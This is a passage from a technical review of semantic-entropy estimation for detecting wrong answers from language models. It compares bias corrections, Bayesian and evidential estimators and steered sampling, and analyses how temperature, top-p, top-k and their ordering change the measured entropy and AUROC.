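A sample of five answers can split into classes in only seven ways. Any correction that uses the counts alone amounts to a list of seven numbers, so we can inspect it in full:

| Split of five answers | Plug-in | Miller–Madow | Chao–Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
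| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.28 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 2.01 | undefined |

When every sampled answer falls in a different class, Good–Turing estimates the coverage as zero and Chao–Shen becomes zero divided by zero. This affects the questions on which the model is most uncertain. With fifty equally likely answers, 38% of samples of ten contain no repeats. A program that uses Chao–Shen needs a special rule for this case, and programs with different rules will give different scores. The hybrid uses the continuous class count instead.

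Good–Turing estimates coverage at 100% when no class appears exactly once, as in a three-to-two split of five answers. For a four-to-one split, it estimates a missing mass of 20% because one answer appears only once. Chao–Shen therefore gives the four-to-one split the higher entropy, while the plug-in estimator gives it the lower one. This reversal may be reasonable, since an answer that appears once is some evidence of other unseen answers, but it depends on a single draw.

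None of the three methods removes the false zeros that occur when all the answers agree, because the counts then include only one answer and give the formulas no basis for a correction.

### Less bias, more variance

An estimator that reacts strongly to lone answers will vary more from sample to sample. For the earlier nine-to-one question with ten draws, the exact figures, in nats, are:

| Estimator | Average (true value 0.325) | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
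|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.267 | 0.214 | 0.22 |
| Miller–Madow | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.24 |
| Chao–Shen | 0.352 | 0.259 | 0.26 |

Both corrections bring the average estimate closer to the truth but increase the typical error on a single question. They are therefore worth using when averaging over a large test set of such questions, but the plug-in estimator is slightly better for a decision about one answer.

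The balance changes when the sample misses many classes, because the plug-in bias is then much larger than the random variation. *SENECA*, the estimator of McCabe and Huang, is meant for this situation. It keeps the Chao–Shen formula but replaces the Good–Turing missing mass with one that satisfies a consistency condition:

1. Guess a value m for the missing mass.
2. Multiply the observed shares by 1 − m, and divide m equally among v unseen classes.
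3. Treat the result as the true distribution, and calculate how much mass a sample of n answers from it would miss on average.
4. If this average equals m, stop. Otherwise adjust m and repeat.

In symbols, with observed shares q, the solution satisfies

m = (1 − m) Σ q (1 − (1 − m)q)ⁿ + m(1 − m/v)ⁿ

McCabe and Huang prove that exactly one solution exists if v stays within certain limits, and their program keeps v within those limits. They obtain v from a separate estimate of the total number of classes.

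For the sample split seven, two and one, the correct number of unseen classes, v, is two. With v = 2, the missing mass is 0.13 and the entropy is 1.01 nats. If v were wrongly set to 10, the missing mass would double to 0.27, but the entropy would rise only to 1.06. This fits McCabe and Huang's finding that their results depend little on how they estimate the number of classes. The method also works when every answer is different, and it doesn't treat coverage as complete merely because no class appears exactly once. Like the other methods, it returns zero for a unanimous sample.

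They compared SENECA with seven other estimators on 72 simulated distributions. These came from eight families, such as equal probabilities or a few common classes with a long tail, each with nine class counts from 2 to 50. They took ten draws per sample and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the root-mean-square error in nats for five of the estimators, averaged over the eight families. The James–Stein estimator moves the observed shares towards equality.

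| Estimator | 2 to 10 classes | 20 to 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.35 | 1.18 |
| James–Stein | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| Grassberger | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Chao–Shen | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| SENECA | 0.28 | 0.52 |

The choice of correction hardly matters when there are no more classes than draws. When there are more, the plug-in and James–Stein errors exceed 1 nat, and SENECA has the lowest error in every family. McCabe and Huang measured bias and variance separately and found that, with many classes, the estimators with the least bias, such as Chao–Shen, tended to have the most variance, while the plug-in estimator tended to have the most bias and the least variance. SENECA had moderate bias and variance. Its error of about half a nat is still large compared with the differences in entropy between many questions. For example, the entropies of two and three equally likely answers differ by 0.41 nats.

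### More accurate estimates and error detection

A correction can improve the detection of wrong answers only if it changes the order of the scores. Ten answers can form groups in only 42 combinations of sizes, and the corrections above rank most of these combinations similarly.

McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven uncertainty scores by how well they separated wrong answers from right ones, allowing for the statistical error in each AUROC. Despite its clearly lower squared error, Chao–Shen placed in the same range, seventh to eleventh, as the plug-in and white-box versions of semantic entropy. The hybrid entropy came fourth or fifth. The top three included the continuous class count of Lin and colleagues, which doesn't estimate entropy, and kernel language entropy, another graph-based score.

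McCabe and Huang found similar results with five models of up to 32 billion parameters and six question sets. SENECA, Chao–Shen and three other corrected estimators all had higher pooled AUROCs than ordinary semantic entropy, but their AUROCs were within about 0.00055 of one another. A variant of SENECA that takes its number of classes from the continuous class count did better, ranking third overall behind the continuous count and the hybrid entropy.

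The scores that gained most in these two studies all use graded entailment between answers. This extra information about meaning probably explains their advantage in detection more than a better estimate of missing mass does.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, combine the two kinds of information in an estimator called SHADE, which needs only the text of the answers. It estimates coverage from the classes seen once and the classes seen twice:

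missing mass = (f₁/n)(1 − 2.08/n^0.7) + 4.1 f₂/n^1.7

For the seven, two and one sample, this gives 0.14. SHADE also computes a soft class count from the entailment scores, using the same kind of network as Lin and colleagues but a different function of its eigenvalues. If the estimated coverage is high, SHADE averages the two class counts, using the coverage to set the weight. If it is low, SHADE uses a smooth version of the larger count. It then converts the combined count into an entropy with a formula like the hybrid's.

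Pan and colleagues compared the estimated number of classes with the number found in 100 answers. At n = 5, the average error was 2.86 classes for SHADE and 4.18 for counting the observed classes. At n = 10, the errors were 3.01 and 3.65. For detecting wrong answers, SHADE had the best mean AUROC at n = 5, 0.694 against 0.671 for plug-in entropy. At n = 10, plug-in entropy scored higher, 0.705 against 0.694, although SHADE still counted classes more accurately.

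The gain at n = 5 calls for caution. At that sample size, the coverage formula gives a missing mass of 0.60 when the answers split into groups of two, two and one, but only 0.33 when all five differ, although the second case should have the higher value. The formula's constants were probably not chosen for such small samples. SHADE also adds (k − 1)/(2n) to its class count, although the paper's text describes subtracting it. That term corrects the bias of an entropy in nats, and there is no evident reason why it should correct a number of classes. Leaving it out lowers the AUROC at n = 5 by only 0.001.

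A larger concern is that the paper reports different results for discrete semantic entropy and plug-in entropy, although its definitions give both the same formula. Discrete semantic entropy has a mean AUROC of 0.639 at n = 5, which differs from that of plug-in entropy by 0.032. This unexplained difference is larger than SHADE's lead of 0.023 over plug-in entropy.

### A belief about the entropy

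All the estimators so far return one number, so a score of zero from two answers looks the same as a score of zero from a hundred. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use Bayesian statistics to get a range of plausible entropies instead. Their method starts with a prior belief about how a model's answers might spread over K classes and updates it with each answer. The mean entropy under the updated belief serves as the uncertainty score, and the variance indicates how far that score might be from the true entropy.

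The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that sum to 1. In effect, the method adds a constant α to the count of every class, including those that have not appeared. With α = 1 and two possible classes, the mean entropy is 0.35 nats after five identical answers and 0.25 nats after ten, and it approaches zero only as more identical answers accumulate.

However, this estimate depends on K, the assumed number of classes. For the sample with counts of seven, two and one, and with α = 1, the mean entropy is 0.85 nats if K is three, 1.17 if K is five and 1.74 if K is ten. The correct K, five, gives almost exactly the true entropy of 1.16 nats, but a user wouldn't know which K is correct.

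Ciosek and colleagues therefore average over different values of K, weighting each by a prior for how common it is. They learned this prior from 200 questions per dataset, with 100 generated answers per question. A user would have to repeat this step for a new model or a different kind of question, and the prior could give misleading results if the new questions had many more possible answers.

The method also uses token probabilities, but it avoids a weakness of white-box semantic entropy by treating the probabilities of the sampled answers as lower limits rather than rescaling them to sum to 1. If the distinct wordings of "Paris" in the sample have a total probability of 0.7, the class "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.7, and the method rules out distributions that give it less. Even one answer can be informative, because the entropy is probably low if the model gave that answer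 a probability of 0.95. Ciosek and colleagues report that these limits are key to the method's good results, so users without token probabilities should not expect the same performance.

Under the usual test procedure, the method's AUROC with two answers per question averaged 0.749 across twelve combinations of three models and four question sets, compared with 0.677 for discrete semantic entropy. With five answers, the averages were 0.781 and 0.765, so most of the advantage had gone.

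The variance of the belief also provides a stopping rule. The program draws answers until the variance falls below a chosen limit, so questions whose entropy is still unclear get more draws. According to the journal abstract, the method detects errors as well as that of Farquhar and colleagues with 53% of the samples. Another version of the paper gives 59%. The saving comes from the prior, token probabilities and stopping rule together. Applying a similar stopping rule to plug-in entropy would make the sample size, and therefore the bias, differ between questions.

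### Treating unseen answers as ignorance

Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, give an example of the information that white-box semantic entropy discards. They ask for whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial". Two of the five sampled answers name George VI, in different spellings, and the others are "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". The answers have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in a second, where every probability is halved. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 makes the two scenarios identical, so white-box semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both.

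Their alternative leaves the probabilities as they are and uses evidence theory, an extension of probability theory that can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. The unseen probability, 0.2 or 0.6, goes to the set of all possible answers. The probability of the vague answer "queen elizabeth" goes to a set that contains Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth.

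To obtain a single score, the method then divides the probability of each set equally among its members. The five possibilities here are George VI, Elizabeth II, another Elizabeth, Edward VIII and everything else. In the first scenario, each receives 0.04 from the unseen probability, giving George VI a total of 0.54. In the second, each receives 0.12, giving George VI 0.37. The evidential entropy is 1.27 nats in the first scenario and 1.52 nats in the second, so the score now reflects how much the sample missed.

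This score does not estimate semantic entropy, because the unseen probability belongs to unseen wordings, many of which may repeat a meaning already in the sample. The method also combines all unseen meanings into one possibility, however many there are.

Answer length also matters. A sampled sentence usually has a very small probability because it could have been worded in many other ways. The samples therefore leave nearly all the probability unseen, and after the equal division the score depends almost entirely on the number of possibilities. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues restrict their claims to short answers. In 40 short-answer experiments on ten Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, with five answers per question, their score outperformed seven baselines overall.

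### Steering the model towards new meanings

The methods above are meant to extract more information from the same answers. Another approach is to change how the program draws them. For the nine-to-one question, most of ten ordinary draws repeat the common answer, and 35% of samples of ten miss the rare answer entirely. If the program could make the two answers equally likely during sampling, only 0.2% of samples of ten would miss one of them.

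The sample would no longer reflect the model's probabilities, but importance weighting can correct this. Each answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the model divided by its probability under the altered sampling. The common answer has a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the rare one has a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If each appears five times, the total weights are 9 and 1, which gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and the correct entropy of 0.325 nats.

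*Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) applies this idea to real models, where the possible answers are not known in advance. As the model writes a new answer, an entailment model compares each possible continuation with the answers already in the sample. The program lowers each continuation's score in proportion to its similarity to the closest earlier answer. Because the new answer is still incomplete when it is compared, Park and Cho first trained the entailment model on sentences cut off at random points.

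With 16 answers per question, the method found more meaning classes than ordinary sampling did. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.68 to 0.77 on CoQA and from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.88 to 0.89 on TruthfulQA. The reported standard deviations are mostly between 0.02 and 0.04, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

Unequal weights make a sample less informative because a few heavily weighted answers dominate it. The effective sample size measures this loss. In these experiments it stayed above 40% of the number of answers, so 16 steered answers were worth more than six equally weighted ones. Park and Cho also describe an adjustment meant to reduce the variance further. However, their printed formula always makes the adjustment zero, because it is a weighted sum of deviations from the same weighted mean, so any benefit would have to come from an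 implementation that differs from the formula.

Steering requires control over the model's token scores during generation, which rules out most models available only through a company's interface. It also takes longer than ordinary sampling, which can produce all the answers in parallel. With steering, each answer depends on the earlier ones, so the waiting time grows with the number of answers.

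*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines steering with adaptive stopping. The method uses a Bayesian estimate with a variance limit, and finds new meanings by perturbing the answers and reweighting the results. At low sampling budgets, it needed about half as many samples as existing methods to achieve comparable detection on four question sets.

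## What do temperature and truncation do to the quantity being measured?

A larger sample or a better estimator brings an estimate closer to the entropy over meaning classes under the chosen decoding settings. Changing the temperature or truncation changes that entropy, and drawing more samples won't reverse the change.

The five-class example shows how far the target can move. Suppose each class is a single token.

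| Decoding settings | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.867, 0.096, 0.024, 0.006, 0.006 | 0.50 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.745, 0.155, 0.058, 0.021, 0.021 | 0.84 |
| T = 1 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.100, 0.050, 0.050 | 1.16 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.462, 0.222, 0.140, 0.088, 0.088 | 1.39 |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.85 | 0.667, 0.222, 0.111, 0, 0 | 0.85 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 reduces the entropy by 0.32 nats. For comparison, estimating the entropy at T = 1 from only ten answers underestimates it by 0.22 nats on average. Sampling a few hundred answers would nearly eliminate this underestimate, but not the reduction caused by the lower temperature.

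Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, write that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. The entropy therefore has no correct value independent of the settings. The value of 1.39 nats is exactly right for the distribution at T = 1.5, and 0.50 is exactly right at T = 0.5. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, warn that too much diversity in the sample can artificially inflate the entropy, while too little can hide real inconsistencies. The word "artificially" wrongly suggests that a setting-independent value exists.

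### How temperature changes the entropy of one token

At temperature T, the softmax function gives a token with raw score zᵢ the probability qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T). This is the same as raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A token that is three times as likely as another at T = 1 is therefore nine times as likely at T = 0.5.

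The effect on entropy follows in four steps:

1. Since ln qᵢ = zᵢ/T − ln Z, the entropy is H = ln Z − m/T, where m = Σ qᵢzᵢ is the average score.
2. Write b for 1/T and differentiate with respect to b. The derivative of ln Z is m, and the derivative of bm is m + b(dm/db). The two m terms cancel, which leaves dH/db = −b(dm/db).
3. The derivative dm/db is Σ qᵢzᵢ² − m², the variance of the scores under the tempered probabilities.
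4. Since db/dT = −1/T², the chain rule gives

dH/dT = Var(z) / T³

Raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single token, because the variance of the token scores is never negative. If all the possible tokens have the same score, the variance is zero and temperature has no effect. For example, two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 nats at every temperature.

In the five-class example, the variance at T = 1 is 0.76, so raising the temperature to 1.1 adds about 0.07 nats. The slope falls from 1.89 nats per unit of temperature at T = 0.5 to 0.28 at T = 1.5, so a temperature difference of 0.1 matters much more at the low end here.

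Because the slope differs between questions, temperature can change which question looks more uncertain. For example, one question might have one answer with probability 0.9 and a hundred with probability 0.001 each, while another has two equally likely answers. At T = 1, their entropies are 0.79 and 0.69 nats. The first falls to 0.002 at T = 0.5 and rises to 3.08 at T = 1.5, while the second stays at 0.69. Error detection depends on the order of the scores, so changing the temperature can affect it even when every entropy is known exactly.

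### The two limits

As T approaches zero, the token with the highest score takes all the probability and the entropy falls to zero, unless several tokens tie for the highest score, in which case they share the probability equally. Without ties, every answer to a question is the same, so semantic entropy is zero whether the model is right or wrong. Programs cannot divide by a temperature of zero, so they switch to greedy decoding. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, does this at temperatures below 0.00001.

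As the temperature T approaches infinity, all tokens become equally likely and the entropy per token approaches the logarithm of the vocabulary size. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) gives the vocabulary of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B as 131,072 tokens, so the maximum entropy is 11.8 nats per token. At that limit, the entropy no longer depends on the model's knowledge or the question.

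A model can get close to this second limit at fairly ordinary temperatures, because a large vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9999 and the other 131,071 share the rest equally. Together, the others have a probability of 0.01% at T = 1, 10% at T = 1.5 and 78% at T = 2. The even split exaggerates the effect, since in a real model some unlikely tokens are much more likely than others. Still, the five-class example understates what high temperatures do to a real model, because it doesn't include this large number of unlikely tokens.

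### Why the entropy of meanings can fall

The derivative applies to the entropy of one token. Semantic entropy combines tokens that share a meaning, and it can fall as the temperature rises. Suppose a model has one wording for "no", with probability 0.4, and six wordings for "yes", with probability 0.1 each. The semantic entropy is 0.67 nats at T = 1. At T = 2, it falls to 0.56 because "yes" has more wordings and rises from 60% to 75%. At T = 0.5, it is also lower than at T = 1, at 0.59, because the single wording of "no" dominates.

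Raising the temperature can also lower the entropy of longer answers, even if every answer has a different meaning. The entropy of an answer is the entropy of its first token plus the average entropy of what follows. Suppose that at T = 1 the first token is A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise, and that A leads to a hundred equally likely answers while B leads to only one. The total entropy is then 4.47 nats. At T = 2, B becomes more likely and the total falls to 4.02 nats, although the entropy of the first token rises.

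These examples are deliberately one-sided. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found the usual pattern, with sampled answers varying more in wording as the temperature rose. But a higher temperature does not guarantee higher semantic entropy on every question.

### Tempering tokens and tempering whole answers

Temperature acts on each token in turn, so sampling at T = 0.5 is generally not the same as squaring the probability of every complete answer and rescaling the results. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two distributions generally differ, and call the belief that they match a common misconception.

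A small example makes the difference clear. The first token is A or B with equal probability. A has one possible continuation, and B has four equally likely ones. There are five complete answers:

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 on each token | Squaring whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer starting with A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Each answer starting with B | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Entropy over the five answers | 1.39 nats | 1.39 nats | 0.78 nats |

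Applying temperature token by token changes nothing here, because the options at each step are equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers raises the ratio of A to each B answer from 4:1 to 16:1. Since there are four B answers, A ends up four times as likely as B overall, with 80% of the probability.

The difference comes from the rescaling, as *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows in a short proof. Both procedures raise an answer's probability to the power 1/T. Whole-answer tempering then divides the result by the same constant for every answer, while token-wise tempering divides it at each step by a number that depends on the text so far. In the example, that number is ½ at the first step, then 1 after A and ¼ after B. An answer beginning with B has a squared probability of 1/64, and dividing by ½ × ¼ returns it to its original value,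 1/8.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive the exact size of the gap. Let α = 1/T, and compare the odds of choosing token a over token b under the two procedures:

(whole-answer odds) ÷ (token-wise odds) = exp[(1 − α)(Hα(a) − Hα(b))]

Here Hα(a) is the Rényi entropy of the continuations that follow a. It generalizes ordinary entropy and is defined as ln(Σ pᵅ) / (1 − α), which equals ln K for K equally likely continuations. In the example, α is 2 and the Rényi entropies are 0 for A and ln 4 for B, so the ratio is 4 and the odds of A over B go from 1:1 to 4:1. At temperatures below 1, whole-answer tempering therefore favours tokens with more predictable continuations.

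Token-wise and whole-answer tempering can even make different first tokens most likely. In Karan and Du's example, one answer beginning with *a* has probability 0.40, and two beginning with *b* have 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.90, but only the ratios matter.) At T = 0.5, the probability of starting with *a* is 39% under token-wise tempering and 56% under whole-answer tempering. As T approaches zero, token-wise sampling always starts with *b* and produces one of the 0.25 answers, while whole-answer tempering always produces the 0.40 answer, which is the most likely. The single answer that many studies draw at T = 0.1 and mark for correctness is therefore not always the model's most probable answer.

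*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes whole-answer tempering as low-temperature sampling with a correction for the tokens still to come. The last token needs no correction because nothing follows it, so the two procedures are the same for one-token answers, as in the five-class example.

Raising the T = 1 probabilities of complete answers to a power therefore does not convert them correctly to another temperature. The error is greatest for meanings with many wordings. If the four B answers above all meant the same thing, the model would be evenly split between two meanings, with a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats at both temperatures. Squaring the answer probabilities would wrongly give 0.50 nats. A correct conversion requires either the whole token distribution at every step or a new set of answers sampled at the new temperature.

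### Answers from one temperature, probabilities from another

White-box methods use the model's probabilities as well as its text, and the two may come from different temperatures. Moslonka and colleagues point out that vLLM and OpenAI's interface typically return probabilities for T = 1, whatever temperature was used to draw the answer. According to its user guide, vLLM by default computes the returned values before it applies temperature or penalties. Users can change a setting to get the final probabilities instead, which include the effects of temperature, top-k and top-p. According to a note in the sampler's code, the previous version returned the final values. Upgrading vLLM could therefore change a white-box score even if the model, the question and the decoding settings stayed the same.

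The quantity that a mismatched score estimates depends on the formula. For the five-class example, the table shows the values that four formulas approach as the number of draws grows, when answers are sampled at temperature T but their probabilities are computed at T = 1. Length normalisation would make no difference here because each answer is one token.

| What the program computes | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
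|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the class shares, without probabilities | 0.50 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| White-box entropy, each distinct answer counted once | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| White-box entropy, each draw counted | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Average of −ln p over the draws | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.44 |

The first row, discrete semantic entropy, uses only the answers and estimates the entropy at the temperature that produced them.

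If the program counts each distinct answer once, it estimates the entropy at T = 1. The sampling temperature affects only which answers it finds and how soon. This makes comparisons between temperatures confusing. With few draws, the score changes with temperature because the sample misses different classes at different temperatures, but with many draws the score no longer depends on temperature.

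If every draw is weighted by its T = 1 probability, including repeats, an answer's total weight is proportional to its frequency times that probability. For one-token answers, this is equivalent to setting the temperature to T/(1 + T), where T is the sampling temperature, so a program that samples at T = 1 computes the entropy for T = 0.5. This error occurs even when the sampling and scoring temperatures match, and lowering the sampling temperature makes it worse.

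The last row shows a common way to estimate predictive entropy. This method gives the cross-entropy, −Σ q ln p, where q is the distribution that produced the answers and p is the one that supplied the probabilities. The cross-entropy equals the entropy of q plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. At T = 0.5 it is 0.69 nats, which matches neither the entropy at T = 0.5 nor the entropy at T = 1.

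The original formula of Kuhn and colleagues averages −ln p over the classes with equal weight. If the probabilities are computed at T = 1, it gives 2.08 nats at any sampling temperature once all five classes have appeared. The entropy of five classes is at most 1.61 nats, so the formula does not converge to an entropy here, although Kuhn and colleagues call it an unbiased estimator of one. They also require the answers to come from the same distribution as the probabilities. They got their best error detection at T = 0.5, where using T = 1 probabilities would break that requirement.

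Moslonka and colleagues score a single answer by averaging the entropy of the token distribution over its positions. They always use the T = 1 probabilities, and argue that this keeps the score stable even if the user samples at a low temperature. The sampling temperature doesn't change the entropy at any position in a given text, but it does affect which text the model writes. In the example with A and B, the average token entropy is 0.35 nats along the A answer and 1.04 along a B answer, so a temperature that made A more common would lower the typical score.

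### Repairing the mismatch with importance weights

Importance weights, which correct for steered sampling, can also correct this mismatch if the user knows the probability of each answer at both temperatures.

When answers are drawn at T = 0.5 and the target is T = 1, the weight is the probability at T = 1 divided by the probability at T = 0.5. The five classes have weights of 0.69, 2.08, 4.15, 8.30 and 8.30. Multiplying the expected shares at T = 0.5 by these weights recovers the T = 1 probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, which give the correct entropy of 1.16 nats.

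Reweighting works less well with few draws. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, here to about 48% of the number of draws. Reweighting also can't recover a class that was never drawn. On average, ten draws at T = 0.5 miss classes that hold 25% of the T = 1 probability, compared with 12% for ten draws at T = 1.

Sampling at a higher temperature than the target works better in this example. Ten draws at T = 1.5 miss 8% of the T = 1 probability on average, and the effective sample size is 92% of the number of draws. The advantage disappears in long answers, because the weight of an answer is the product of the weights of its tokens. If every token were an independent choice like this one, the effective sample size would fall to 43% for ten-token answers and 1.5% for fifty-token answers.

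Computing the weights also takes more information than many interfaces provide. The probability at T = 0.5 requires the sum of squared probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each step. vLLM can return the full distribution, but OpenAI's interface returned at most 20 tokens per step when Moslonka and colleagues wrote. Twenty tokens are usually enough for temperatures below 1, because squaring makes the missing tail negligible, but not for temperatures well above 1, where the tail can have most of the probability.

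Weights can also be used to sample from whole-answer tempering. *Power-SMC* (2026) draws tokens from a convenient distribution and applies an exact weight at each step. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that although the method's target is exact, a run with a limited number of parallel partial answers only approximates it. Tomihari and Sato prove that the way of choosing the next token that keeps the weights most even depends on all possible continuations, so no low-compute adjustment to the token probabilities reproduces whole-answer tempering in general.

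### Truncation removes answers for good

A temperature between 0 and 1 makes rare answers rarer but leaves every answer possible, while truncation gives some answers a probability of exactly zero. In the five-class example, top-p at 0.85 removes the two rarest classes, so no number of draws will produce them. Importance weights cannot recover them, because there are no draws to weight.

Estimates of missing mass don't account for the classes that truncation removed. If each of the three remaining classes appears at least twice in the sample, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 100%. This is correct for the truncated distribution, but the deleted classes had 10% of the model's probability at T = 1.

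Truncation can only lower the entropy of a single token's distribution, because it removes the least likely tokens and concentrates the probability on the rest. Semantic entropy can still rise, as with temperature. In the "yes" and "no" example, keeping only five of the seven tokens removes two wordings of "yes", which makes the two meanings equally likely and raises the semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.69 nats.

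Top-p has its most drastic effect on steps where the model is fairly confident, because it keeps only the most likely token if that token has a probability of at least p. For example, the right and wrong answers about the drug sotorasib, G12C and G12D, differ in one letter. Suppose that letter is a single token, with probabilities of 0.92 for C and 0.08 for D. At T = 1 without truncation, the entropy is 0.28 nats and the model would give the wrong answer 8% of the time. Top-p at 0.9 reduces the entropy to zero, so a user would see no disagreement between samples.

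This affects comparisons between studies. Farquhar and colleagues used T = 1 with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50, while McCabe and colleagues used T = 1 with no truncation. Both call the result semantic entropy at T = 1, but they estimate different quantities.

Losses can also build up over a long answer. Top-p keeps at least a share p of the probability at every step, so the n-token answers that can still be sampled have a total probability of at least pⁿ at T = 1. With p = 0.9, this minimum is 35% for ten tokens and 12% for twenty. The actual loss is usually smaller than these minimums allow, because at many steps the discarded tokens have much less than 10% of the probability. A meaning can still be sampled as long as at least one of its wordings avoids the discarded tokens.

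Top-k gives no such guarantee. Herbold and Lemmerich explain that the kept tokens may hold nearly all the probability or, if the distribution is flat, a share of only k divided by the vocabulary size. Top-k also caps the entropy of each token's distribution at ln k, which is 3.91 nats for k = 50.

At T = 1 the cap rarely matters. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found that the median probability outside the ten most likely tokens was below 0.0001. Their upper bound for the entropy of a tail with total probability Q, spread over M tokens, is

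Q(ln M − ln Q)

For Q = 0.0001 and M = 40 (the number of other tokens that top-k at 50 would allow), this gives about 0.001 nats. But the median describes a typical token, and most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict. The few that determine which answer is given may have much larger tails.

At high temperatures, the result can depend almost entirely on top-k. In the earlier example with one token at 0.9999, the tail had 78% of the probability at T = 2. Setting k to 50 reduces that to 0.1%.

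### The order of temperature and truncation

A program can apply temperature before truncation or after it. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones in either order. Top-p depends on the probabilities themselves, and the order matters. These are the entropies for the five-class example with top-p at 0.85:

| Temperature | No truncation | Temperature first, then top-p | Top-p first, then temperature |
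|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.43 |
| T = 1 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| T = 1.5 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

At T = 0.5, applying temperature first raises the most likely token's probability to 0.867, so top-p discards all the others. If top-p comes first, it uses the original probabilities and keeps three tokens. At T = 1.5, applying temperature first flattens the distribution, so top-p keeps four tokens instead of three. Temperature therefore has a larger effect when it comes first, because it also changes which tokens top-p keeps.

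Decoding software commonly applies temperature either before or after truncation. vLLM applies it before top-k and top-p. The manual for Debian's *llama-server*, a program for running open models on a user's own machine, lists temperature last in the default order. Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* on sampling warns that the order of these steps changes the final distribution.

The *llama-server* defaults are a temperature of 0.8, top-k of 40, top-p of 0.95 and min-p of 0.05. This min-p setting discards every token whose probability is below 5% of the most likely token's. A user who sets the temperature to 1 but keeps the other defaults is still sampling from a truncated distribution.

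The effect of min-p also depends on whether truncation comes before or after temperature. With min-p at 0.05 and T = 0.5, all five classes in the example survive if truncation comes first, because even the rarest has 1/12 of the top probability. If temperature comes first, that ratio falls to 1/144, and only two classes survive.

The difference can be extreme at high temperatures. In the earlier example of a token with probability 0.9999 and a long tail, suppose T = 2 and top-p is 0.9. If top-p is applied first, only the likely token remains and the entropy is zero. If temperature is applied first, top-p keeps about 114,000 tokens to reach 90%, and three-quarters of the draws come from the tail.

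## How much do error-detection results change with temperature and number of samples?

Changing the temperature or the sample size can change an entropy estimate by several tenths of a nat. Most studies, however, report AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly biased estimate can still rank answers perfectly. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to questions it gets right and has fifty equally likely answers to questions it gets wrong. Ten draws underestimate the entropy of the wrongly answered questions by 1.73 nats on average, but these questions still practically always score above the others, so the AUROC is 1.

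### Ranking and level

When the true entropies of right and wrong answers are closer together, a small sample lowers the AUROC. Some pairs of a right and a wrong answer tie at an estimated entropy of zero because all the sampled answers agree. In other pairs, random variation or uneven bias in the estimates gives the right answer the higher entropy.

For example, suppose every question has two possible answers. The rarer one has probability 0.1 on questions the model gets right and 0.3 on questions it gets wrong. The true entropies are 0.325 and 0.611 nats, so ranking questions by true entropy would give an AUROC of 1. With entropy estimated from n sampled answers, the AUROC is 0.77 at n = 5, 0.87 at n = 10 and 0.95 at n = 20. At n = 5, 26% of the wrong-right pairs have tied scores.

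AUROC can also stay stable while the scores themselves change a lot, because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers. In this example, if each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 barely changes the AUROC at n = 10, from 0.87 to 0.88. But at T = 1, a system that flags every answer with a score above 0.4 nats would flag 85% of the wrong answers and 26% of the right ones. At T = 0.5, the same threshold would flag only 47% of the wrong answers and fewer than 1% of the right ones.

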